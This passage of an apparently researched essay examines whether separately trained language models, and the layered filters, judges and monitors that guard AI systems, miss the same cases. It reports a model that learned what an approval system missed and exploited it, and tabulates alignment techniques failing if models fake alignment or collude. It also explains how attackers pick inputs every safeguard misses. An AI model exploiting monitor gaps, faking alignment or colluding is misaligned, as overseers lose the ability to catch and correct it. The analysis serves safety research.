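As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of either study with newer models. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available to them. Among the 12 they did test, the stronger models' failures had less in common with those of other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes, but a vote among copies of one model may not become much more useful. The existing trials are also too short to show the reliability that the most demanding applications need. If a launch interceptor program makes no mistakes on a million inputs, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about three inputs per million.

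## Do separately trained AI models make the same mistakes?

Companies that train language models separately are like programming teams that work independently, but their models learn from overlapping text and sometimes from one another's output. Researchers have mostly used multiple-choice tests to see whether the models make the same mistakes, because each question has a fixed set of wrong answers to compare.

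*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. The data were existing answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm leaderboard had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options each, and Hugging Face's had 349 models' answers to 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

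On questions that both models got wrong, the average pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42.3% of the time on Hugging Face. If the models had picked wrong answers at random, those rates would have been 33% and 12.7%. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than chance predicts.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, an even higher figure than in the earlier test. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

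### Failing together and answering alike

Two models can fail on the same question without giving the same wrong answer. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, two separately drawn models both fail on question x with probability θ(x)². The difficulty θ(x) is the sum, over all the wrong answers w, of the probability θw(x) that a model gives that answer. So

P(both give the same wrong answer to x) = Σ θw(x)², summed over all wrong answers w

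Kim and colleagues measure how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. This rate doesn't depend on how often both are wrong, so two models that are both wrong on only ten questions can still score 100% if their answers match on all ten.

Two models can often give the same wrong answer even when nothing links them except the question. Suppose three quarters of the wrong answers to a four-option question go to one tempting option, and the rest are split evenly between the other two. Two models that answer independently will then agree in 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%, of the cases where both are wrong, which is about the average on Helm.

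Flaws in a test can have a similar effect. Suppose a test has 70 easy questions, 25 hard ones, and five with the wrong answer in the key, all with four options. Two models answer the easy and hard questions independently, and when they fail, they pick at random among the wrong options. The weaker model fails on 10% of the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, and the stronger model fails on none of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Both give the true answer to the five miskeyed questions, so they are scored as making the same mistake on each.

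| Expected number of questions | Two weaker models | Two stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| One model marked wrong | 27 | 12.5 |
| Both marked wrong, if all questions were equally hard | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| Both marked wrong | 14.7 | 7.25 |
| Both give the same "wrong" answer | 8.2 | 5.75 |
| Agreement when both are marked wrong | 56% | 79% |

On the five miskeyed questions, two models that both answer correctly are marked wrong for the same answer. The stronger pair looks more alike only because it makes fewer errors, so these questions make up a larger share of them. Without the miskeyed questions, agreement would be 33% for both pairs, as chance predicts. But because some questions are harder than others, the weaker models would still fail together about twice as often as their overall error rates predict, and the stronger ones about four times as often.

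The number of options also matters, because any two models that both get a two-option question wrong must give the same answer. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), for example, four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about writing systems, and all four were wrong on 172. This is evidence that they fail on the same questions, but it can't show whether they would have chosen the same wrong answer if there had been several.

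Accuracy also limits how much two models can differ, since they can disagree only when at least one of them is wrong. In the example, the weaker models could disagree on up to 54 questions and the stronger ones on up to 25. The number of matching answers therefore tends to rise as models improve, which is why Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong.

Wrong answer keys alone are unlikely to explain their results. To raise agreement on Helm from 33% to 60%, about 40% of the questions that an average pair of models both missed would need wrong answer keys. That is hard to believe for models that miss many questions, but less so for the most accurate ones. Tempting wrong options more plausibly explain most of the excess agreement.

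### Which models are most alike?

Kim and colleagues used regression to estimate how each of several characteristics was associated with agreement between models, holding the others fixed. Agreement between models from the same developer was higher by about two percentage points on Helm and seven on Hugging Face. Agreement between models with the same base architecture was nearly eight points higher on Hugging Face, the only source with enough information to test this. Many models there are modified versions of others, so some pairs that share an architecture may also share much of their training.

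More accurate models agreed more often. The table below applies the regression coefficients to pairs of models from different developers, with different architectures where these are known. "Strong" and "weak" mean one standard deviation above and below average accuracy.

| Agreement when both are wrong | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Two strong models | 74% | 45% |
| One strong and one weak model | 58% | 38% |
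| Two weak models | 52% | 39% |
| Random choice among wrong options | 33% | 13% |

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its own group. Their score, called CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

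The observed agreement includes agreement on correct answers and takes into account the probability each model gives to each option. The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the questions and the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree as often as expected, and 1 is the maximum. Scores were higher in the more accurate groups.

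This correction removes the agreement that comes from accuracy alone, but not the agreement caused by flawed or tempting questions. In the example with five miskeyed questions, κ would be 0.30 for the weaker pair and 0.48 for the stronger pair, even though the models answer independently. Goel and colleagues checked whether question difficulty explained the trend. They found only slightly more similarity on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not a major factor. Their check does not rule out wrong answer keys, which could affect easy questions as well as hard ones.

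### Scores and forecasts

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They scored 450 of the combinations by hand and subtracted these scores from the models' scores to get each model's errors. The correlation between two models' errors was typically about 0.65. It was higher when both models' scores were close to the human ones. Having the same developer made no clear difference.

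Part of this correlation comes from the human scores. If the person who scored a résumé was too generous, every model will seem too harsh on it, and the models' errors will look alike even if the models have nothing in common.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market to see how such overlap could affect applicants. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of models, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so the 20% is not an error rate, but it does show that being assessed by several models gives an applicant little protection against being rejected everywhere.

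In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now several generations old, for the probability of a "yes" on 568 already resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77 and ranged from 0.74 to 0.82.

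The models may have learned some of the outcomes in training, but when Spiro removed 154 questions that all three had answered correctly with extreme confidence, the average correlation was almost unchanged at 0.78. By the usual formula for averaging correlated estimates, k forecasters whose errors have correlation r are equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. Three forecasters with r = 0.77 are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones (Spiro gives 1.3).

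But subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts makes their errors correlated, even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose that half of all events happen, and two people independently pick probabilities at random, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The outcome has a variance of 0.25 and each forecast a variance of 0.09, so the two people's errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.09), or 0.74. That is almost as high as the correlation Spiro measured.

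The models' forecasts were much better than random, so this example exaggerates the problem. The Metaculus community's forecasts allow a rougher but more realistic estimate. Their mean squared error was 0.084, while the models averaged about 0.175. If each model had departed from the community forecast in its own way, unrelated to the outcome or to the other models, the correlation would have been about 0.084/0.175, or 0.48. The measured correlation was 0.77, which suggests that the models share errors beyond what made the events hard for everyone to predict. One reason may be that Metaculus forecasters had seen news that was missing from the models' prompts.

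Spiro notes that correlations between human forecasters' errors are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions. A better test would compare the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not. Every question within a group has the same outcome, so differences in outcome cannot create a correlation.

How much models' mistakes overlap varies by task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) compared models on 500 everyday calculations. Gemini 2.5 Flash had correlations of about 0.38 to 0.54 with most of the other models, which correlated more strongly with each other.

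### Confident mistakes

A model sometimes answers a repeated question differently, so a wrong answer may be due to chance. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) looked at answers that models gave consistently. Ding compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models from Anthropic on 46 graduate-level, four-option questions. GPT-4.1 answered each question 50 times per run and the Claude models ten times, and Ding used each model's most common answer to each question.

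| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 3.2 |

On the questions that both missed, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer about 85% of the time and the Claude models about 78%, so the mistakes were mostly consistent. The overlap was statistically significant for Haiku and Sonnet but not for Opus.

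Ding's figures for chance agreement account for models' preferences among answer letters. GPT-4.1 chose D only about 15% of the time, even after he shuffled the options. Two models that both avoid D will agree more often by chance because they have fewer wrong options to choose from. To correct for this, Ding shuffled each model's wrong answers among the questions while keeping the number that fell on each letter the same.

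This evidence is still weak. With 12 shared errors, an observed agreement of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 20% to 80%. The three comparisons also use the same questions, and all four models missed six of them. On one of those six, the answer key listed B and every model chose D. Ding warns that some of the questions seem ambiguous or mislabelled, and a few bad questions would greatly affect the results in so small a sample.

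### Predicting which models will fail together

People could choose better combinations of models if they could predict which ones will make different mistakes. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict this by comparing how models write. They collected 50 responses to each of 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6.

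Their method uses a compression program, which shortens a file by exploiting repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed length of text x, and C(xy) that of two texts joined together, then the distance between them is

(C(xy) − the smaller of C(x) and C(y)) / (the larger of C(x) and C(y))

The distance is small if the program can predict most of the second text from the first. Two texts may also seem close because they use the same characters equally often. Tieman and Markou therefore scrambled the characters in each response, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distances that could be predicted from the new ones. This left the part that depended on the order of the characters.

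The researchers then gave the same models questions from ten other tests, five times each. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both gave the same wrong answer, out of the cases where at least one was wrong. To account for wrong options that many models choose, they used the other 36 models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match by chance.

Pairs of models that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers. After adjusting for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning, the rank correlation between difference in writing and overlap in wrong answers was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122). It was negative on all ten tests, but clearly different from zero on only four. Without these adjustments, the corrected overlap was 0.167 for the pairs that wrote most alike and 0.086 for those that wrote least alike, where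 0 is the overlap expected by chance. Similarity in meaning alone made almost no difference to the overlap.

The relationship is consistent in direction but weak. A correlation of −0.216 accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in the ranks, and even the pairs that wrote least alike shared more errors than expected by chance. The chance calculation assumes that two models' failures on a test are independent, so questions that are hard for every model count as extra overlap. The measure also combines failing together with choosing the same wrong answer, so it is unclear which of these a difference in writing predicts. Tieman and Markou did not test whether choosing models that write differently would make a vote more reliable.

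### Are stronger models more alike or more distinct?

Kim and colleagues found that stronger models' errors were more alike. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways. The two studies examined different questions, which is why their results seem to conflict.

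The studies differ partly in what they count as the same error. Kim and colleagues measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Nogueira and colleagues counted the tests that two programs both failed, whether or not their outputs matched. As models improve, they could fail together less often but give the same wrong answer in a larger share of those failures, so both results could be correct.

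The studies also compared different pairs of models. The code study compared each strong model with all the others, most of which were weaker. In Kim and colleagues' data, the highest agreement was between two strong models. On Hugging Face, a strong model and a weak one agreed slightly less often than two weak ones did, which fits the code study. On Helm, a strong model and a weak one agreed more often than two weak ones did, so the difference in pairs cannot be the whole explanation.

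The score in the code study also tends to make programs look different when one is better than the other. With ten tests, two programs that fail the same ones score 3. If one program fails five tests and the other fails only one of those five, they score 1, even though the better program fails no test that the other passes. The least similar pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 0.80. Among programs that had passed the basic tests, 80% of GPT-OSS's were fully correct, but only 45% of Gemini's were. Two weak models, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, were one of the most similar pairs, scoring 2.40.

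The choice of problems may also matter. The code study filtered out very easy and very hard problems, but the leaderboards did not, so the errors that two strong models share there may include many on questions with incorrect answer keys or unusually tempting wrong options.

In Kim and colleagues' data, the strength of the trend depends heavily on the measure. When they counted matching wrong answers among all questions that at least one model missed, two strong models on Hugging Face agreed no more often than two weak ones, at about 26% for both. This does not remove the trend entirely. If stronger models failed independently, both would be wrong on a smaller share of these questions, so their percentage should have been lower than that of the weak models.

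Goel and colleagues compared models within the same group to avoid the problem of unequal accuracy, and still found that stronger models were more alike. The trend therefore seems real for multiple-choice tests, although errors in the answer keys may exaggerate it. There is no good evidence yet that it extends to code, where nobody has tested whether equally strong models produce matching wrong outputs.

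### Why do the models share mistakes?

Hard or misleading questions almost certainly cause some of the overlap. But every pair of models on a leaderboard answered the same questions, so the questions cannot explain why some pairs agree more than others depending on their developer, architecture, accuracy and writing style. Sharing a developer or architecture adds only two to eight percentage points to agreement, while the average pair is 27 to 30 points above chance. Most of the overlap therefore comes from something nearly all the models have in common, which could be the questions or similar training.

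Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, as might happen if the questions required the same missing knowledge. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. After Ali corrected for this, the little that remained was barely significant, and he linked it to that model and two pairs of near-duplicates. This is evidence against large shared gaps in knowledge, but it does not contradict Kim and colleagues, because the correlations Ali measured are unaffected by questions that every model gets wrong or by which wrong option a model chooses.

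Shared training data is an obvious possible cause, since the large models all learn from much of the public internet. Spiro offers some indirect support. Human forecasters before the release of ChatGPT and the models overestimated the chance of "yes" most in roughly the same subjects, with a correlation of 0.87. He concludes that the models learned human biases from what people had written. But the correlation covers only five subjects, and both sets of biases depend largely on the same outcomes. If unusually few of the predicted technologies arrived, for example, people and models would both seem too optimistic about technology.

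Later stages of training may also make models more alike. After a model has learned from general text, developers train it to follow instructions, and Goel and colleagues found that the link between accuracy and similarity was stronger among models that had gone through this stage. They also looked at models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual transformer design, and tentatively concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to prevent this similarity.

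Training one model on another's output could pass on specific mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that two models on Helm, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two. Similar training data alone would be unlikely to produce such close agreement, so the models may have a common origin, or one may have learned from the other. Such pairs are too rare to explain the average agreement between models. Many developers may have trained on text from the same few models, which could have a weaker but widespread effect. None of these studies traced which models had learned from which.

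## Should AI safeguards be expected to miss the same cases?

Developers usually protect an AI system with several safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, run filters on its inputs and outputs, and may have another model monitor its actions. Engineers call this layering defence in depth. Dung and Mai (2025) note in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to it in describing their approach to safety. As with N-version programming, its benefit depends on how often the layers fail together.

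### From versions to safeguards

Eckhardt and Lee's model needs few changes to fit safeguards. A case x is a request, response or action that a safeguard should stop, and a failure is a miss. The set of programs that a team might have written becomes the set of safeguards of a certain kind that a developer might have built, such as filters trained on different samples of data. The difficulty θ(x) is the chance that a safeguard drawn at random from this set will miss case x. As with programs, if some harmful cases are harder to recognize than others, separately drawn safeguards will on average miss cases together more often than they would if their misses were independent.

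Harmful cases do seem to vary in difficulty. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models, which are language models trained to recognize harmful text. It scored them by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model catches more harmful text and flags less harmless text. On examples based on Instagram's rules, the models averaged 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for people misrepresenting their identity.

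If an alarm from any one safeguard is enough to block a case, adding another safeguard cannot cause more misses, provided it does not interfere with the others. It can cause more false alarms. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests, together they wrongly block between 1%, if they block the same requests, and 2%, if they block entirely different ones. If each filter's error rates stay the same, more overlap in their errors means fewer false alarms in total but more harmful requests that both filters miss.

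A training method is harder to fit into this scheme than a filter because it changes which cases reach later safeguards. A model that has learned to refuse obviously harmful requests will produce fewer harmful responses, but a larger share of the rest may be hard for a filter to detect.

### Which assumptions still hold?

The model treats each safeguard as a separate draw, but many safeguards have a common origin. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compared four public guard models, two based on Meta's Llama models, one on Mistral's and one on Google's Gemma. One of the Llama-based models was Aegis Guard. *ThinkGuard* (2025) reports that Aegis Guard's developers built a version of it on Llama Guard, Meta's own guard model, and that the two behave very similarly.

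A shared base model can make misses dependent even if every case is equally difficult. Suppose a developer builds two filters for messages in a certain language, and half of the available base models know that language well. A filter misses 2% of harmful messages if its base model knows the language well and 20% if it doesn't. If the developer picks a base model at random for each filter, the probability that both miss a harmful message is 0.11², or 1.2%. If both use the same randomly chosen base model, the probability is the average of 0.02² and 0.2², or 2.0%. Salako and Strigini call this a common influence, and it adds to any dependence that varying difficulty causes.

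Base models from the same family also tend to make similar mistakes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images and found an average error correlation of 0.67 between models from the same family and 0.53 between models from different families. Choosing different families should therefore help, but most of the correlation remains.

Shared training data can have the same effect as a shared base model, and so can a shared written policy, which serves as a filter's specification. If the policy leaves out a kind of harm, every filter trained to follow it is likely to let that harm through. Tests may not reveal the gap, because the people who label the test cases may follow the same policy.

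The formulas also assume that a given program always fails or always works on a given input. AI monitors are less consistent. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), three models judged 100 sampled actions again, one at a time instead of in batches, and each model changed between 10% and 16% of its verdicts. The formulas can allow for this by using probabilities instead of ones and zeros, as Littlewood did for hardware. A bigger practical problem is that the monitor may change. In Yang's experiment, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches with a different version of Claude Opus from the one requested, and in most cases only the call records showed the change.

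The model also omits the possibility that a safeguard is switched off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons had not run on any traffic through its human-feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, though outside vendors had vetted them. The gap did not depend on how hard a conversation was to classify, so an estimate of joint misses based only on classifier tests would have left it out. Similarly, a calculation for two reactor protection systems would be too optimistic without the term that Littlewood and Rushby add for problems the channels share.

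### What an attacker changes

The biggest difference between AI safeguards and most software is that an attacker may choose the inputs. The formulas for joint failure average over the usage profile, but an attacker who knows which cases are hard can send only those, and then the average over ordinary traffic no longer describes the risk. *Redundancy and diversity in security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) argues that a probabilistic approach is still valid for security and that some of the basic insights about diverse software apply there too.

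Suppose each of two safeguards misses half of the 1% of harmful cases that are hardest for it, and 0.1% of the rest. Each then misses 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.6%, of all harmful cases. The table compares what happens when the same cases are hard for both safeguards and when their hard cases do not overlap.

| Chance that both safeguards miss | Same hard cases | Different hard cases |
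|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic, if misses were independent | 0.0036% | 0.0036% |
| Ordinary traffic, actual | 0.25% | 0.0011% |
| Cases the attacker chooses | 25% | 0.05% |

In the first column, the attacker chooses cases that each safeguard misses half the time, so both miss with probability 0.5 × 0.5. In the second, any case that is hard for one safeguard is easy for the other, so the attacker succeeds with probability at most 0.5 × 0.001. Against a single safeguard, the attacker would succeed half the time. Adding a second safeguard halves that rate if both have the same hard cases, and divides it by 1,000 if their hard cases differ.

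On ordinary traffic, the first pair misses only one harmful case in 400, less than half the rate of either safeguard alone. A developer who tested it on a representative sample of past traffic could measure this rate accurately and still not know how the pair would perform against someone who looked for its weaknesses. The calculation assumes that the attacker can recognize the hard cases and that those cases serve the attacker's purpose, which may not be true of every attacker.

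The attacker can also try more than once. The 25% is an average over the pairs of safeguards a developer might have built, but the attacker faces one particular pair, which either stops a given case or does not. If the results for different cases are independent, someone who tries ten different hard cases has a 94% chance of getting at least one past the first pair and about a 0.5% chance against the second. If the safeguards respond the same way every time, a case that gets through once will keep getting through until the developer notices and changes something.

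The attacker may be the AI system itself. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that a model working over long periods can learn what an approval system misses and exploit it to achieve its goals. After such incidents, OpenAI paused internal use of the model and rebuilt the safeguards to assess sequences of actions as well as single actions.

The overlap between layers may not matter against a sufficiently capable attacker. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) modelled attacks on computer networks that run diverse software. Assuming that the programs' vulnerabilities were independent led to an overestimate of the effort an attacker would need. But when the attacker could exploit any vulnerability, the correlation between vulnerabilities made no difference to the network's security. In the example above, such an attacker could turn any harmful request into a form that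 defeats each safeguard separately.

### Do filters and monitors miss the same cases?

Few researchers have directly measured whether AI safeguards miss the same cases. Yang found only one earlier study of correlated failures among the layers of an AI defence. Developers more often publish accuracy figures for individual safeguards, but these don't show which cases each safeguard missed, so they can't be used to determine whether the misses overlap.

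*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports some of the overlap between the errors of three guard models. One of them, Jev, judges whether responses are harmful so that other models can learn from its verdicts. It confidently passed 30 of the 267 responses in a test set that people had labelled harmful. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of those 30, when only about three would be expected if the two models' errors were independent. The third model, WildGuard, missed 16. Mistaken labels could explain some of the overlap, as wrong answer keys could in multiple-choice tests. But if most of the labels are right, using Jev to train a model and Llama Guard 3 to filter its output is risky, because both would miss some of the same harmful responses.

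Yang's study is larger and compares different kinds of safeguard. It concerns AI agents, which can do damage such as deleting a database. Yang checked 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a safeguard should have blocked. The safeguards were four language models acting as judges (GPT-5.5 and three Claude models) and a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of an action.

| | First misses | Second misses | Both miss | Independence predicts |
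|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 10.5% | 10.5% | 5.2% | 1.1% |
| Rules and a Claude judge | 13.4% | 10.5% | 1.3% | 1.4% |

The second judge therefore halved the misses, while the rules cut them by a factor of about eight, despite being less accurate than the judge on their own. To compare such pairs, Yang calculates how many independent layers would give the same result. If P is the chance that every layer misses and g is the geometric mean of their separate miss rates, this number is

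n = ln P / ln g

The two Claude judges are together worth about 1.3 layers (ln 0.052 / ln 0.105), while the rules and the judge are worth about 2.1. When Yang counted only an outright block as a success, every pair of judges was worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and every pairing of the rules with a judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1. Using judges from different companies helped little, as GPT-5.5 and a DeepSeek model were together worth only about 1.3 layers.

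The rules' independence is less certain than it appears from these figures. The rules and the Claude judge in the table missed only seven cases together, and Yang's formal tests could not establish independence for any pairing. The rules' developers had also tuned them on some of the actions and added new rules when others exposed gaps. On 87 dangerous actions of kinds the rules did not target, they missed 53%. Even if the rules failed independently of another safeguard, they would still let through about half of the actions of these kinds that it missed. On a set of risky commands from another research team, where every safeguard missed most cases, the overlap between the rules' misses and the judges' misses was about halfway between complete overlap and what independence would produce.

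Improving one safeguard does not necessarily improve the safeguards as a whole. When Yang added more rules, the rules alone missed a fifth fewer cases, but the rules combined with any three judges missed the same cases as before, because those judges had already caught every dangerous action that the new rules stopped. Adding the original rules to three judges, however, usually helped more than adding a fourth judge. In total, over the four possible sets of three judges, the rules caught 86 actions that the judges had let through, while the fourth judge caught 22.

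Whether referring an action to a human counts as catching it also affected the results. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to a human reviewer. It missed 1.4% of the actions if these count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. The lower figure is right only if a reviewer then stops the action. Yang had no data on human reviewers, who might have trouble judging the same actions as the models do.

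Yang estimated how much of the overlap between judges came from some actions being harder than others. The estimates ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on which other safeguards Yang used to gauge difficulty and how referrals were counted. The rest might come from shared training, or from differences in difficulty that this method did not capture.

Developers have also done some testing of this kind. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), from Anthropic, compared a probe, a small classifier that reads the protected model's internal activity, with two filters that read the conversation from outside the model. The probe's scores correlated less with the main filter's scores than the second filter's did, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the main filter also lowered the success rate of attacks much more than combining the two filters did. This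 agrees with Yang's result that a different mechanism helps more than another safeguard of the same type. But the correlation between scores does not measure how often two safeguards miss the same cases, since they may rank most conversations differently and still miss the same few dangerous ones.

### Safeguards under attack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) included an attacker who adapted to the safeguards, unlike in Yang's cases or those in *Jev-as-a-Reward*. They placed seven safeguards around two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and used automated attacks to try to obtain 100 kinds of harmful response. The safeguards included a guard model, two probes and two filters based on simple statistics of the text.

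Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three easily confused questions: whether the same kinds of request can defeat each safeguard when the attacker adapts to each in turn, whether two safeguards miss the same message, and how often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards together. The third matters most to a developer. Answering one question doesn't answer the others, because a request may defeat two safeguards when it is worded differently for each, even if no single wording defeats both.

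On Vicuna, attacks on different safeguards tended to succeed for the same kinds of request. The correlations between pairs of safeguards, excluding the guard model, ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Most of this pattern came from Vicuna itself, which was easier to attack with some requests than with others. Even with no safeguard, two separate runs of the same attack had an average correlation of 0.62. Adjusting for these differences between requests reduced the average correlation between safeguards by 71%. On Llama-2 the reduction was only 34%, but attacks on it succeeded so rarely that these correlations are unreliable.

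When all seven safeguards received the same 800 attack messages, four of them each left Vicuna's own response unchanged for at least 770. Two of the four blocked nothing and so had a correlation of exactly 1. This is little evidence about their designs, because two filters that never respond to an attack will always fail together. These filters were set to block only 1% of ordinary text, and at that setting one of the probes caught 89% of plainly worded harmful requests but none of the attack messages produced to defeat it. Safeguards' failures can therefore overlap quite differently under attack than in an ordinary test.

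The full set of safeguards did worse than expected from the performance of its parts. The table gives the attacks' success rates against the six safeguards other than the guard model.

| Six safeguards on Vicuna | Attack success |
|---|---|
| No safeguards | 74% |
| Strongest of the six alone | 65% |
| Six together, product of their separate rates | 14% |
| Six together, predicted from requests that defeated every one separately | 47% |
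| Six together, measured | 57% |

The 14% is far too low partly because multiplying the rates counts Vicuna's own refusals six times. But even the more careful prediction, which does not assume independence, was ten percentage points too optimistic. One reason such predictions can fail is that some layers change the message or the instructions that reach the model, so later layers receive different input than they did when tested alone.

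The guard model made a much greater difference. It reduced attack success from 74% to 3% by itself. Adding the other six safeguards reduced it to 2%, which was not a statistically significant improvement. A second kind of attack, using a thirtieth of the computing budget, got past the guard model 19% of the time. A developer who saw only the first result might have concluded that one safeguard was enough.

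These experiments used models from 2023 that are much weaker than current ones, and Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that the results depend on the particular safeguards, attack and model. The experiments are good evidence that measuring safeguards separately can be misleading, but a poor guide to how often safeguards on a current commercial system would fail together.

### Models that judge models

Developers increasingly rely on language models to evaluate other models, and a model acting as judge may overlook mistakes it would make itself. Goel and colleagues tested this with the same similarity score they used to show that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. They gave 39 models 8,707 exam questions without answer options. Nine models, some of them among the 39, then marked each answer right or wrong without seeing the answer key.

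AI judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Much of this correlation arises because accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher marks. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

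Using a judge from another company does not completely avoid the bias, because the bias depends on how similar the judge and the model are, not only on whether they are related. The experiment does not directly show that judges miss the errors they would make themselves, since a judge could also give a similar model higher marks by wrongly rejecting fewer of its correct answers. The experiment also used exam questions, so it is unknown how strongly the effect applies to monitoring for harmful behaviour.

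Similarity between models also matters in training. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, a method developers hope will let people supervise systems more capable than they are. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the stronger model improved more when its mistakes differed from the weaker model's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. The weaker models evidently passed on some knowledge that the stronger ones lacked, which would have been impossible if both had made the same mistakes.

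*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) applies this concern to software that AI systems write, protect and test. If models with the same background do all three jobs, they may introduce a flaw, fail to defend against it and never test for it. The paper's evidence is mostly indirect. It includes the launch interceptor experiment, which measured shared errors in programs written by coding agents, and Goel and colleagues' study of shared errors in answering questions. Neither study followed a flaw through all three stages.

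### Do alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

Dung and Mai considered methods for making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. If ten such methods each fail with probability 0.1 and their failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they all fail in exactly the same circumstances, that probability is 0.1, the same as with only one method.

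Dung and Mai examined seven real techniques to find out where they fall between these extremes. In *human feedback*, people rate a model's outputs and the developer trains the model to produce outputs they would rate highly. In *AI feedback*, another model does the rating. In *weak-to-strong* training, described above, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. In *debate*, two AI systems argue before a human judge. *Representation engineering* identifies the internal activity associated with concepts such as honesty and changes it. *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In *iterated amplification*, a person divides a hard task among AI systems and then trains a new system on the combined result.

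Dung and Mai then asked which of these have a non-negligible chance of failing under each of seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models start pretending to be aligned early in training | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
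| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Narrow training, such as on insecure code, causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging a task is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Models generalize from safety training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | |

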